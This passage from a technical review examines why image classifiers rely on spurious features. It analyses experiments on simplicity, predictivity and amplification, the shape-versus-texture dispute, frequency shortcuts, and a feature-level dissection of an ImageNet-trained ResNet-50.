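The second experiment instead made the core feature, the digit, the simpler option. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even a perfect digit reader was right only 85% of the time. Each image had a watermark in its last column of pixels that identified its environment, using one of 50 random patterns per environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could use the watermark to interpret the colour and predict every training label, including the flipped ones, but it would fail in a new environment. Because the digits were simpler, the theory predicts a switch away from them as the data grow.

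The two cases imply a range of dataset sizes in which a network relies on the core feature. With less data than this, it uses a shortcut that is too simple, and with more, it learns a complex predictor that is more accurate on the training distribution but less reliable elsewhere. Collecting more data therefore helps against the simple kind of spurious feature but can hurt with the complex kind. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training set can act as regularisation, although using it that way requires knowing which kind of spurious feature the data contain.

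To make predictions, they had to put a number on $L(p)$. For each feature they trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features, so that only that one could help. They trained on increasingly large sets and added up the extra loss on new examples compared with the fully trained network:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big),$$

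where $p_i$ is the predictor trained on the examples before $i$, and $p_N$ is the final one. A feature is simple in this sense if a network needs few examples to learn it.

They then trained fresh networks on the original mixture of features, at many dataset sizes. To measure how much each network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. They located the switch at the dataset size where one feature's drop overtook the other's. In both experiments, this was where the compression costs crossed. As the theory predicted, making the colour less predictive moved the first switch to a smaller dataset size. The theory also predicts that a larger bank of watermark patterns delays the second switch, and it accounted for the effect of bank size.

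The predicted switches match the observed ones impressively closely, but both come from training the same kind of network. The researchers measured how many examples each feature needs when it is the only useful one, and used this to predict which feature the network relies on when several are available. This prediction could have failed if the features had interacted. Its success does not establish that the features the network relies on take less computation. A feature that a network learns from few examples because it is large or bright would also get a low $L$, so this measure doesn't separate simplicity from amplification.

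The same measure might explain a result that seemed to contradict the theory. In the noisy-linear experiment, an ideal compressor should have switched to the slabs, because relying on the linear feature required about 4,000 bits over the whole training set. But if a network has to see more than about 4,000 examples before it does better than chance on the slabs alone, learning the slabs takes that network more than 4,000 bits, and keeping the linear feature takes fewer. Nobody appears to have tested this, although it would only require the learning curve for the slabs without the linear feature.

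The experiments test only one architecture, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Marty and colleagues attribute this to the computation required, since every point on a learning curve means training a network from scratch. The method also requires a list of the competing features and a way to shuffle each one independently, which is possible for coloured digits but rarely for photographs.

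One implication that is easier to check in ordinary networks is that pretraining on varied images should reduce the number of bits a complex core feature adds, because the network already contains much of what it needs to compute that feature. The network should then switch away from a shortcut at a smaller dataset size. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the complexity of a spurious feature.

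## Tests on photographs: backgrounds, texture and spatial frequency

Tests on photographs have been better at showing which feature a network relies on than at explaining why, because researchers can't control how large, predictive and complex each feature is the way theorists can in the solvable models. A researcher can count how often a forest appears behind a landbird, but can't look up how much computation a network needs to recognise a forest.

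### Backgrounds behind birds, smiles on faces

Hermann and colleagues followed their synthetic experiments with tests on two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. They drew training sets of 1,200 images from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. In CelebA, the label was "attractive" and the competing feature was whether the person smiled. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights and tested them on images where the two features agreed and images where they disagreed.

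As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose steeply on test images where the background matched the bird and fell on those where it didn't. The same happened in face classification as smiling became more predictive.

As in their synthetic experiments, Hermann and colleagues compared the networks with the best possible (Bayes-optimal) classifier, and found that the networks were far more sensitive to the background. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classes are equally common, the optimal classifier reads both features perfectly, and the two features err independently. If the background has a predictivity of 0.9 and the picture shows a waterbird on land, the bird gives odds of 99 to 1 for "waterbird" and the background gives odds of 9 to 1 for "landbird", so the combined odds are 11 to 1 for "waterbird". With a background predictivity of 0.95, they are still about 5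 to 1.

So predictivity alone does not explain the networks' behaviour. But the optimal classifier is given the bird's identity, while a network has to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 photographs. If the background has a predictivity of 0.95, it matches the wrong label in only about 60 of those photographs. The networks might have overused the background because it is simpler than the bird, because it is larger, or because 1,200 photographs are too few for learning to recognise birds.

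### The circularity objection

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available to these networks than the bird. By availability they mean whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity warrants, so the conclusion follows from the definition. The term is acceptable as a name for the gap between use and predictivity, but as an explanation it is circular: the network prefers the background because the background is more available, and the evidence for its availability is that the network prefers it. No experiment could contradict this explanation, because if the networks had relied too heavily on the bird, the same reasoning would have made the bird the more available feature.

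It is easy to make the same mistake with "simple", by calling a feature simple because the trained network relies on it. The slab experiments avoid this by measuring simplicity as the number of thresholds, which does not depend on the trained network. For Waterbirds, linear probes on an untrained network could provide a similarly independent measure.

Another way to avoid the circular reasoning is to change a property of the feature, predict the effect, and then train new networks to test the prediction. Hermann and colleagues did this with the backgrounds.

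### Making the background less available

They altered one property of the Waterbirds images at a time, trained networks on the altered images and measured accuracy where bird and background disagreed. Each kind of alteration involved at least 500 training runs. The alterations were:

- enlarging the bird, on a scale from 5% to 95%, so that it covered more of the background;
- dividing the background into a 3 × 3 grid and deleting between one and eight of the cells;
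- removing the background's colour;
- blurring the background, in the extreme case until only patterns that repeat at most twice across the image remained;
- adding random noise to the background.

All of these made the networks rely more on the bird. Hermann and colleagues also compared networks trained with birds at 40% and 80% size, using methods that estimate which pixels influence a decision. On the same test photographs, the first network depended mainly on the background and the second on the bird, so the change in training had changed what the network learned. The alterations also affected a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet when the researchers trained only its last layer on the birds, although pretraining helped.

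The experimenters chose each alteration in advance and the networks could have ignored it, so this evidence is not circular. But most of the alterations do not test simplicity. Enlarging the bird or deleting patches changes how much of the picture each feature fills, which is closer to amplification. Noise may also make the background harder to identify, and so lower its effective predictivity.

Removing colour comes closest to a test of simplicity. A grey forest fills as much of the image as a green one, but it lacks the feature that Hermann and Lampinen found easiest to read from untrained networks, at least in their artificial pictures. But the network also loses useful information along with this simple cue. Blurring keeps coarse patterns, yet reliance on the background fell, which doesn't fit the idea that networks prefer coarse patterns because they are the simplest.

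### The cue-conflict test

Backgrounds in Waterbirds are spurious by construction. Texture is harder to call spurious, since spots are good evidence of a leopard. The dispute over texture goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, in which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of elephant skin.

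On silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. This could be because such pictures looked unlike their training data, so Geirhos and colleagues designed a test with more natural images. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They then computed the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

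The share of shape answers was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for the 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly selected painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, its share rose to 81%, so the architecture did not force the preference for texture.

Several later papers argue that the score exaggerates the preference for texture. In a cue-conflict image, the texture fills the background as well as the object. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, made the background white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. It also rose as they enlarged the object. They attribute this to the fact that doubling an object's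 width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its outline. Part of the preference therefore comes from how much texture the image contains.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to scoring by a ratio. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. This matters because most answers match neither category when networks can choose among all their labels. On average, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks then identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. People also struggled with the textures, and their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

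Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate images. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The lower figure is partly due to the design, which was meant to make the two kinds of cue equally recognisable. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, such as clocks and strawberries, so the benchmark does not compare two cues to the same object.

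### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the more basic objection that a network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. They therefore removed one kind of cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

The study used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the parts of an object. A bilateral filter suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and converting the image to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each.

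The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
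| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape harmed every network by far the most. It also harmed people most, though they lost much less performance than most networks. A modern training recipe more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained, so the architecture was not the main reason for its weakness. Burgert and colleagues caution that such recipes may include distortions similar to the shuffled patches, which would make the test images more familiar to the network.

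These results contradict those of Geirhos and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and in the table, ResNet-50 with basic training does lose slightly more performance from suppressing texture than from disrupting global shape. Much of the disagreement is about whether a small recognisable part, such as an eye or a wheel, counts as shape or texture.

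Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on datasets from three fields. Networks trained on ordinary photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have none. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others did, perhaps because repeated patterns define classes such as farmland. All the networks had the same architecture and basic training procedure, so these differences come from the data. They probably reflect which cues predict the label in each field, although textures can also be easier to read in some kinds of image than in others.

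### A reply about unequal damage

A network can lose more accuracy from shuffled patches than from smoothing simply because shuffling destroys more information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features that no network has learned, and compute the ratio $J$ of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage done by a transformation is

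$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is 0 if the categories remain as separable as before. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, and shape by warping the image smoothly instead of cutting it up. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least for these two transformations.

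Matching the damage is sensible, but it may not be what reversed the result. Even without matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. The choice of transformations therefore seems to matter as much as the matching. Blur also damages shape, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from weakened outlines. On a scale where 1 means fully preserved edges, Burgert and colleagues measured 0.66 for Gaussian blur and 0.80 for the bilateral filter.

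The measure of damage also has limits. Jiang and colleagues fit its category space, which has up to 512 dimensions, to 800 images, so it could easily include chance patterns that separate the clean images and disappear after any alteration. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the transformations, models, dataset and reference features. On current evidence, older convolutional networks appear to depend heavily on local detail, while the balance between texture and shape appears to depend on how the experimenter removes each.

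### Whether texture is simpler than shape

None of these experiments measures how much computation texture and shape require. It would be circular to call texture simple because networks rely on it in cue-conflict images. Hermann and Lampinen's measurements on untrained networks suggest instead that shape is the simpler feature, since probes decoded it more easily than texture when the networks were shown artificial images.

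Geirhos and colleagues report one relevant measurement on photographs, made with BagNets. These are versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small windows of the image and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. The figures below are top-5 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the right class is among the five the network scores highest.

| Largest window (pixels) | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted ImageNet |
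|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9 | 79.0 |

Ordinary ImageNet images contain many cues that fit into a tiny window. After repainting removes the texture, most of the remaining cues need wider windows. In a convolutional network, the window each unit can respond to grows from layer to layer, so the first few layers can't detect a cue that needs a wide window. This is some evidence that texture is simpler, and it doesn't depend on which cue an unrestricted network prefers.

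This evidence does not show that simplicity causes the preference for texture. The 9 × 9 result also shows that local patterns are highly predictive in ImageNet, and Wolff and Wolff's experiments show that the amount of texture matters. A test of simplicity would need images in which texture and shape predict the label equally well and supply a similar amount of signal.

### Recognising a class from a few frequencies

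Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. They used ten ImageNet classes and the following procedure:

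1. Remove one frequency from the images of a class and record how much the network's loss rises. Repeat this for every frequency.
2. Keep the 5% of frequencies whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only these frequencies remain, and classify them again.

If the network still recognises the class, those few frequencies are sufficient. If it also assigns many filtered images of other classes to it, the frequencies trigger the answer whatever the picture shows. Wang and colleagues diagnose a shortcut when both rates are high, as in these cases:

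| Network | Class | Filtered images of the class recognised | Filtered images of other classes assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, with repainted training images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | airliner | 54% | 22% |
| VGG16 | container ship | 70% | 42% |

On unfiltered images, ResNet-18 recognised 96% of the zebras and mistook 0.2% of the other images for zebras. Training on repainted images removed the texture-based zebra shortcut, but the network acquired a shape-based one for Siamese cats. A vision transformer could also use the frequencies selected for that network. From those frequencies, it recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and assigned 22% of the other images to that class.

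Wang and colleagues then tested whether such shortcuts harm performance on new kinds of image. They collected paintings, sketches and toys of related classes, using horses in place of zebras. ResNet-18 classified 3% of the horses as zebras, compared with an average of 37% across the ten pairs of classes. They attribute this failure to reliance on stripes. But horses are not zebras, and "ox" was also a possible answer, so a network that used shape correctly could also have failed this test.

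Ranking frequencies one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. To find these, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) divides the frequency range into patches, tests random combinations of them, and narrows the search over several stages. It treats the best set from the last stage as the one that dominates classification of its class.

### Whether the preferred frequencies are low

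Earlier work found that networks fit low frequencies first in regression, where they learn to output a number. Wang and colleagues tested whether this holds for classification, using artificial 32 × 32 pixel images. They divided the frequencies into four bands and built four datasets. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single band, and the other three classes drew on three or four bands. ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when its band was the highest. Photographs of zebras likewise have unusually strong middle and high frequencies.

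So frequency shortcuts do not always use low frequencies. This need not contradict the work on regression, which concerns the frequency of the learned function, not the image. A low-frequency function can still respond to fine detail. A small filter in the first layer can detect narrow stripes, so a cue of high spatial frequency may take very little computation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to simplicity bias. However, they ranked the artificial classes by complexity only by eye, and the class they judged simplest was also the most distinctive, because it alone lacked three of the four frequency bands. For the photographs, they computed distinctiveness from the images without using a network. At each frequency, they counted the classes with less energy than the class in question and subtracted the number with more. Zebras and hummingbirds were highly distinctive by this measure,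 and networks learned to recognise both early in training. The measure avoids circularity because it does not depend on what a network learns, but it is closer to predictivity than to complexity. It also did not reliably predict shortcuts. Although hummingbirds were distinctive, ResNet-18 recognised only 40% of filtered hummingbirds and assigned only 2% of other images to that class.

The sets of frequencies are not evidence of simplicity, because the procedure selects them for their effect on the trained network. A small number of frequencies also does not imply that a network needs little computation to recognise the feature. The outline of a Siamese cat may remain when only 5% of the frequencies are kept, but a network may still need many layers to recognise it.

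## Dissecting a trained ImageNet network

The frequency tests identify cues that are enough for a network to recognise a class, but they don't measure how much computation those cues take. Fel and colleagues measured this directly for a network trained on ImageNet. They split the network's activations into 10,000 features, gave each feature a complexity score K, and compared that score with how much the feature contributes to the network's answers.

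### Extracting the features

The researchers trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) for 90 epochs, or passes through the training set. It classified 78.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, in line with similar studies. The last layer before the class scores has 2,048 channels, each of which produces a 7 × 7 grid of responses.

To find features in this layer, Fel and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation. Let $A$ be a table of activations with one row for each position in each training image and one column for each channel. The method searches for two tables $Z$ and $D$, neither with negative entries, that minimise

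$$\lVert A - ZD \rVert_F,$$

the square root of the sum of all squared errors. Each row of $D$ is a direction in the space of activations and defines one feature. Each entry of $Z$ is the strength of one feature at one position. Non-negative numbers suit this layer because its ReLU units never output anything below zero. They also mean that features can add to one another but not cancel out. The 1.2 million training images supplied about 58 million rows. For a new image, the researchers keep $D$ fixed and solve for the strengths that best reproduce the activations.

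Replacing the network's activations with the reconstruction $ZD$ left more than 99% of its predictions unchanged, so the 10,000 features together contain nearly everything the last layer uses.

Good reconstruction does not show that these are the right features, though. A set of 10,000 directions could include each of the 2,048 channels as its own direction and reproduce any activations perfectly. Many different sets of features are equally good by the formula, and the one the procedure returns depends partly on where the algorithm starts and when it stops. Fel and colleagues found that some of their directions lie almost entirely along one channel while others are spread over many, with no clear relation to complexity. They acknowledge that other extraction methods might give features with different properties.

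### From sky to whiskers

There were too many features (10,000) to inspect one by one, so the researchers sorted them into 150 groups of features with similar directions and picked 30 that covered the range of complexity. They averaged K within each group and generated images that strongly activate the group to see what it responds to.

| Complexity | What the groups respond to |
|---|---|
| Low | sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
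| Medium | poor image quality, trademarks, parts of people |
| High | ears, curves, whiskers, insect legs |

The network has features for people even though ImageNet has no class for humans, presumably because people appear in photographs of other things, such as musical instruments. Watermark features are among the simple ones, probably because a network can detect overlaid text from its local pattern without reading it. Whiskers and insect legs, the two most complex groups, are both thin filaments. Fel and colleagues connect this with the known difficulty networks have in following a line through an image.

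People chose these names by looking at generated pictures, and the researchers call this part of their study exploratory. But the ranking fits the usual view that networks detect colours and simple patterns in their first layers.

### How features reach the last layer

Each block of a residual network computes

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell(f_\ell(x)).$$

The first term, the residual branch, copies the block's input. The second, the main branch, is what the block's own layers add to it.

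Fel and colleagues tested which features reach the last layer mainly through these copies by comparing the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations in each branch at every block. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the same pairs of images are similar in both sets of values. For the simple features, the residual branch carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards, and later blocks changed it little. For the complex features, the similarity rose gradually in both branches. Repeating the analysis with V-information instead of CKA, on a different ResNet-50 with its own set of features, gave the same overall pattern.

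Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the features. A low K means linear probes can read a feature from early layers, so it has to be present there. The gradual rise for complex features is more informative, because a high K would also fit a feature that appears all at once near the end. But the comparison combines 100 features, and if each appeared abruptly at a different block, the combined result would still look gradual.

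The comparison also partly answers the objection that K depends on a feature's scale. Multiplying a feature by a constant changes its K but not its CKA, and the two groups also differed in CKA, so scale alone can't explain their K scores. At least at the extremes, K seems to separate features the network computes early from those it computes late.

### Importance in a linear layer

The network's class scores are linear functions of its last layer of activations, which makes a feature's contribution easy to define. Let $w$ be the 2,048 weights for one class, and write the activations as $f \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

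$$y = f \cdot w \approx \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot w).$$

Feature $i$ contributes $c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$ to the score. Deleting the feature changes the score by exactly this amount, whatever other features are present. The contributions add up to the score, and the only error comes from the reconstruction. The network averages its activations over the 49 positions before this step, but averaging is also linear, so the result still holds.

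An earlier layer would have no such exact answer. Suppose a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and both $a$ and $b$ equal 1, so its output is 1. Deleting either input reduces the output to 0, so each input seems to account for all of it. A common method, which multiplies each input by the gradient with respect to it, also gives each a contribution of 1, for a total of twice the output. In the last layer, the gradient with respect to $z_i$ is $d_i \cdot w$, so the same method gives exactly $c_i$.

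Fel and colleagues define the importance of a feature as the average of $|c_i|$ over images, using the score of the predicted class. They take the absolute value because a feature can also matter by lowering a score. Sea in the picture, for example, might lower the score for "tractor". Most of the features that lowered scores were simple.

In the finished network, complex features were generally less important than simple ones, a trend that was absent after the first epoch. The researchers show this in a scatter plot of all 10,000 features but do not give a correlation coefficient.

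Even when measured exactly, a feature's contribution to a score (its importance) can differ widely from its effect on the decision (the network's reliance on it). The network chooses the class with the highest score, so only differences between scores matter. For example, two of ImageNet's dog breeds, the Norfolk and the Norwich terrier, differ mainly in whether the ears hang or stand up. If grass adds 2 to both breeds' scores and ear shape adds 0.3 to one of them, grass has more than six times the importance, but only ear shape affects which breed scores higher.

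### Support features

When Fel and colleagues gradually removed features from the network, starting with the most complex, its performance dropped noticeably. They call these "support features", a large set of features that each matter little but together matter a good deal. For example, a thousand features with an importance of 0.01 each can shift a score by 10 if their effects all go in the same direction. They compare this with earlier work on pruning, in which deleting seemingly unimportant parts of a network reduced accuracy on rare kinds of image.

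Judging by the terriers, the drop may also occur because complex features are the ones that separate similar classes, where a small contribution is enough to change the answer. Testing this would require removing equal numbers of simple or randomly chosen features and comparing the resulting mistakes. Fel and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

A separate analysis in the same paper complicates the overall trend. When the researchers mapped the features by similarity, animal-related features had above-average complexity. They suggest this is because telling animals apart takes precise detectors. They also describe these features as more predictive and as driving classification. In that passage, they call simple features, such as grass and waves, "support" features. So for a large part of ImageNet, the more complex features also seem to be the more important ones.

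Complex features are less stable, which could explain the overall trend without simplicity bias. Noise changes their values more, and fewer neurons carry them redundantly. The noise test used 100 random samples at each of three noise strengths, and the result was the same when the researchers measured the range of a feature's values instead of the variance. If complex features also vary more between ordinary photographs of the same object, they are less reliable evidence, and a good statistical learner would also give them less weight. However, artificial pixel noise only roughly approximates that kind of variation.

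### Whether variance produces the trend

K's dependence on scale, described earlier, could by itself make complex features look less important, because a feature that varies more tends to score as both simpler and more important. I inferred this from the formulas, and the size of the effect in the network is unknown.

Here are three imaginary features. Probes predict each one with an average $R^2$ of 0.6, and each has $d_i \cdot w = 0.5$. In any image, each feature is either absent (strength 0) or present at a fixed strength.

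| Share of images with the feature | Strength when present | Variance | K | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

A plot of these features would show importance falling as complexity rises, although all three take the same amount of computation. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before computing K would give all three a K of 0.40, and the trend would disappear.

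Fel and colleagues do not report standardising the features. They expect the network's normalisation steps to keep the features' variances near 1, but those steps act on whole channels, and each feature is measured along a direction found by the factorisation. A feature that is zero in most images can therefore have a variance far from 1 even if every channel has a variance of exactly 1.

The effect could also be smaller than in the table, because the last layer can compensate for a weak feature by giving it a larger weight. If $d_i \cdot w$ were 1.0 for the second feature, it would be as important as the first, and its K would still be 0.85. Repeating the plot with standardised features would settle the matter without any new training.

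Standardising would not correct for prevalence, the share of images in which a feature appears. Fel and colleagues note that when two features have the same weight, the more frequent one will have the higher average importance. Suppose whiskers add 3 to a score but appear in 2% of images, while grass adds 0.3 and appears in 30%. Grass then has the higher average importance, 0.09 against 0.06, although whiskers add ten times as much to the score of any image that contains both. Averaging only over the images in which a feature appears would avoid this.

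Prevalence probably doesn't explain the whole complexity ranking. More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so ears must be common in the training images, yet ears score as complex. Watermarks are probably much rarer and score as simple.

### What this adds to the argument about shortcuts

The study is relevant to the first premise of the argument, that networks prefer features that are simple to extract. Its advantage over the slab and digit experiments is that it examines features a network learned from ordinary photographs instead of features that researchers designed. But testing this premise also requires controlling for predictivity, and Fel and colleagues did not measure how well each feature predicts the labels. Simple features might have greater importance because they are better predictors or more common.

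The study does not test the second premise, that spurious features are often simpler than core features, because the researchers never labelled any feature as spurious or core. Their list includes sky and grass, which usually belong to backgrounds, and ears and whiskers, which usually belong to animals, but whether a feature is core depends on the class. Grass is presumably a core feature of a golf course, even though it is only background in a picture of a cow. A proper test would therefore label features class by class and compare the K scores of spurious and core features.

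The results also come from one architecture and one training schedule, as Fel and colleagues point out. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) suggests that the general progression from simple to complex also holds for vision transformers. For each neuron, it scores the complexity of the five images that activate the neuron most strongly. The average score rises from layer to layer in every model except DINOv2, which was trained without labels. In DINOv2, the average peaks in the middle layers, dips and rises again at the end. However, this analysis measures how complex the images look, not how much computation a feature takes, and it does not cover the features' importance.

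### Two features learned equally well

In a network trained on photographs, complexity, predictivity and prevalence vary together. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) separated them by training networks on artificial tasks. Lampinen and Hermann also co-wrote the ImageNet study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

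In the basic experiment, the inputs are lists of zeros and ones, and a network with four hidden layers has to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature is the value of one entry in the list. The hard feature is the parity of four other entries, meaning whether their sum is odd. The two features are independent and equally common. Because they don't predict the same label, the network has to learn both, and it reaches 100% accuracy on new examples for each.

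The researchers then asked how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounts for. A linear probe predicts a feature from the activations, but here the regression runs the other way, from the feature value $v$ to the vector of activations $h$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(v) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}(v)$ is the best linear prediction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The direction of the regression makes a large difference. Suppose a layer has two units, one of which outputs +10 or −10 for the easy feature and the other +1 or −1 for the hard feature. A linear probe reads both features perfectly, but the easy one explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%.

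In *Representation biases*, a follow-up about what such results mean for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the trained network and the hard one only around 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

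This difference in variance did not reflect a difference in influence. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations with and without a feature, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. With a suitable multiple, they could reverse the network's output for either feature on every test example without changing its output for the other. Reversing the output for the hard feature took a smaller change. The output layer was evidently more sensitive along that direction, and this kind of compensation would weaken the artefact in the table above.

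### Why the easy feature takes up more of the layer

One possible reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. A linear probe could already decode it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it well, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained much more of the variance.

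The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Exclusive or, for example, can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". Each version requires different intermediate results, which appear in the activations alongside the answer. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all possible patterns of the inputs that determine the hard feature (16 patterns for four binary inputs). This captures any intermediate result that depends only on those inputs. When the network learned both features at once, a large gap between the two features remained. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished or, in some cases, slightly favoured the hard feature.

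So the order of learning and the greater variety of ways to represent a hard feature together cause the gap. Prevalence has a similar effect. In another experiment, some features were present in half the examples and others in a tenth. The network computed all of them perfectly, but the rarer ones explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. In the ImageNet study, prevalence can therefore change how the network represents a feature, as well as affecting the average that defines importance.

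Networks do not always favour easy features. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. In convolutional networks without residual connections, colour, the easiest to learn, explained the most variance. In an 18-layer residual network, shape explained the most, although the network learned it most slowly. When the picture also contained two distracting objects, the same architecture favoured colour and texture. Some fully connected networks also came to favour the hard feature slightly when trained to convergence with certain optimisers and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The residual networks are the most relevant exception because Fel and colleagues dissected a larger network of the same family.

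A final experiment by Lampinen and colleagues links how a network represents features to how much a classifier relies on them. They trained new classifiers on the last hidden layer's activations in networks that had learned both features. In the new task, both features predicted the label equally well. When both were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. This happened with both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

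The easy feature is still simpler in terms of the original inputs, but a linear model can read both features from this layer, so extracting either one now takes the same amount of computation. The main remaining difference is how strongly the layer represents them. In the earlier discussion of synthetic data, simplicity and amplification were separate causes of availability. Here simplicity seems to lead to amplification, since training on a simple feature produces a layer that amplifies it, and a classifier trained on that layer then favours it.

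### Features that extraction methods can miss

Most methods for extracting features, including non-negative matrix factorisation, try to reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error. In the basic experiment, a reconstruction without the easy feature would lose over half the variance, while one without the hard feature would lose about a twentieth, even though the network needs both. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and it rose above chance only with at least four directions. They warn that sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set, may have the same weakness.

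The check by Fel and colleagues gives some protection against this because it compares predictions, not variance. If their 10,000 features had lost something the network often relies on, more than 1% of the predictions would have changed. But a complex feature that determines the prediction for one image in a thousand could be missing without affecting this figure much.

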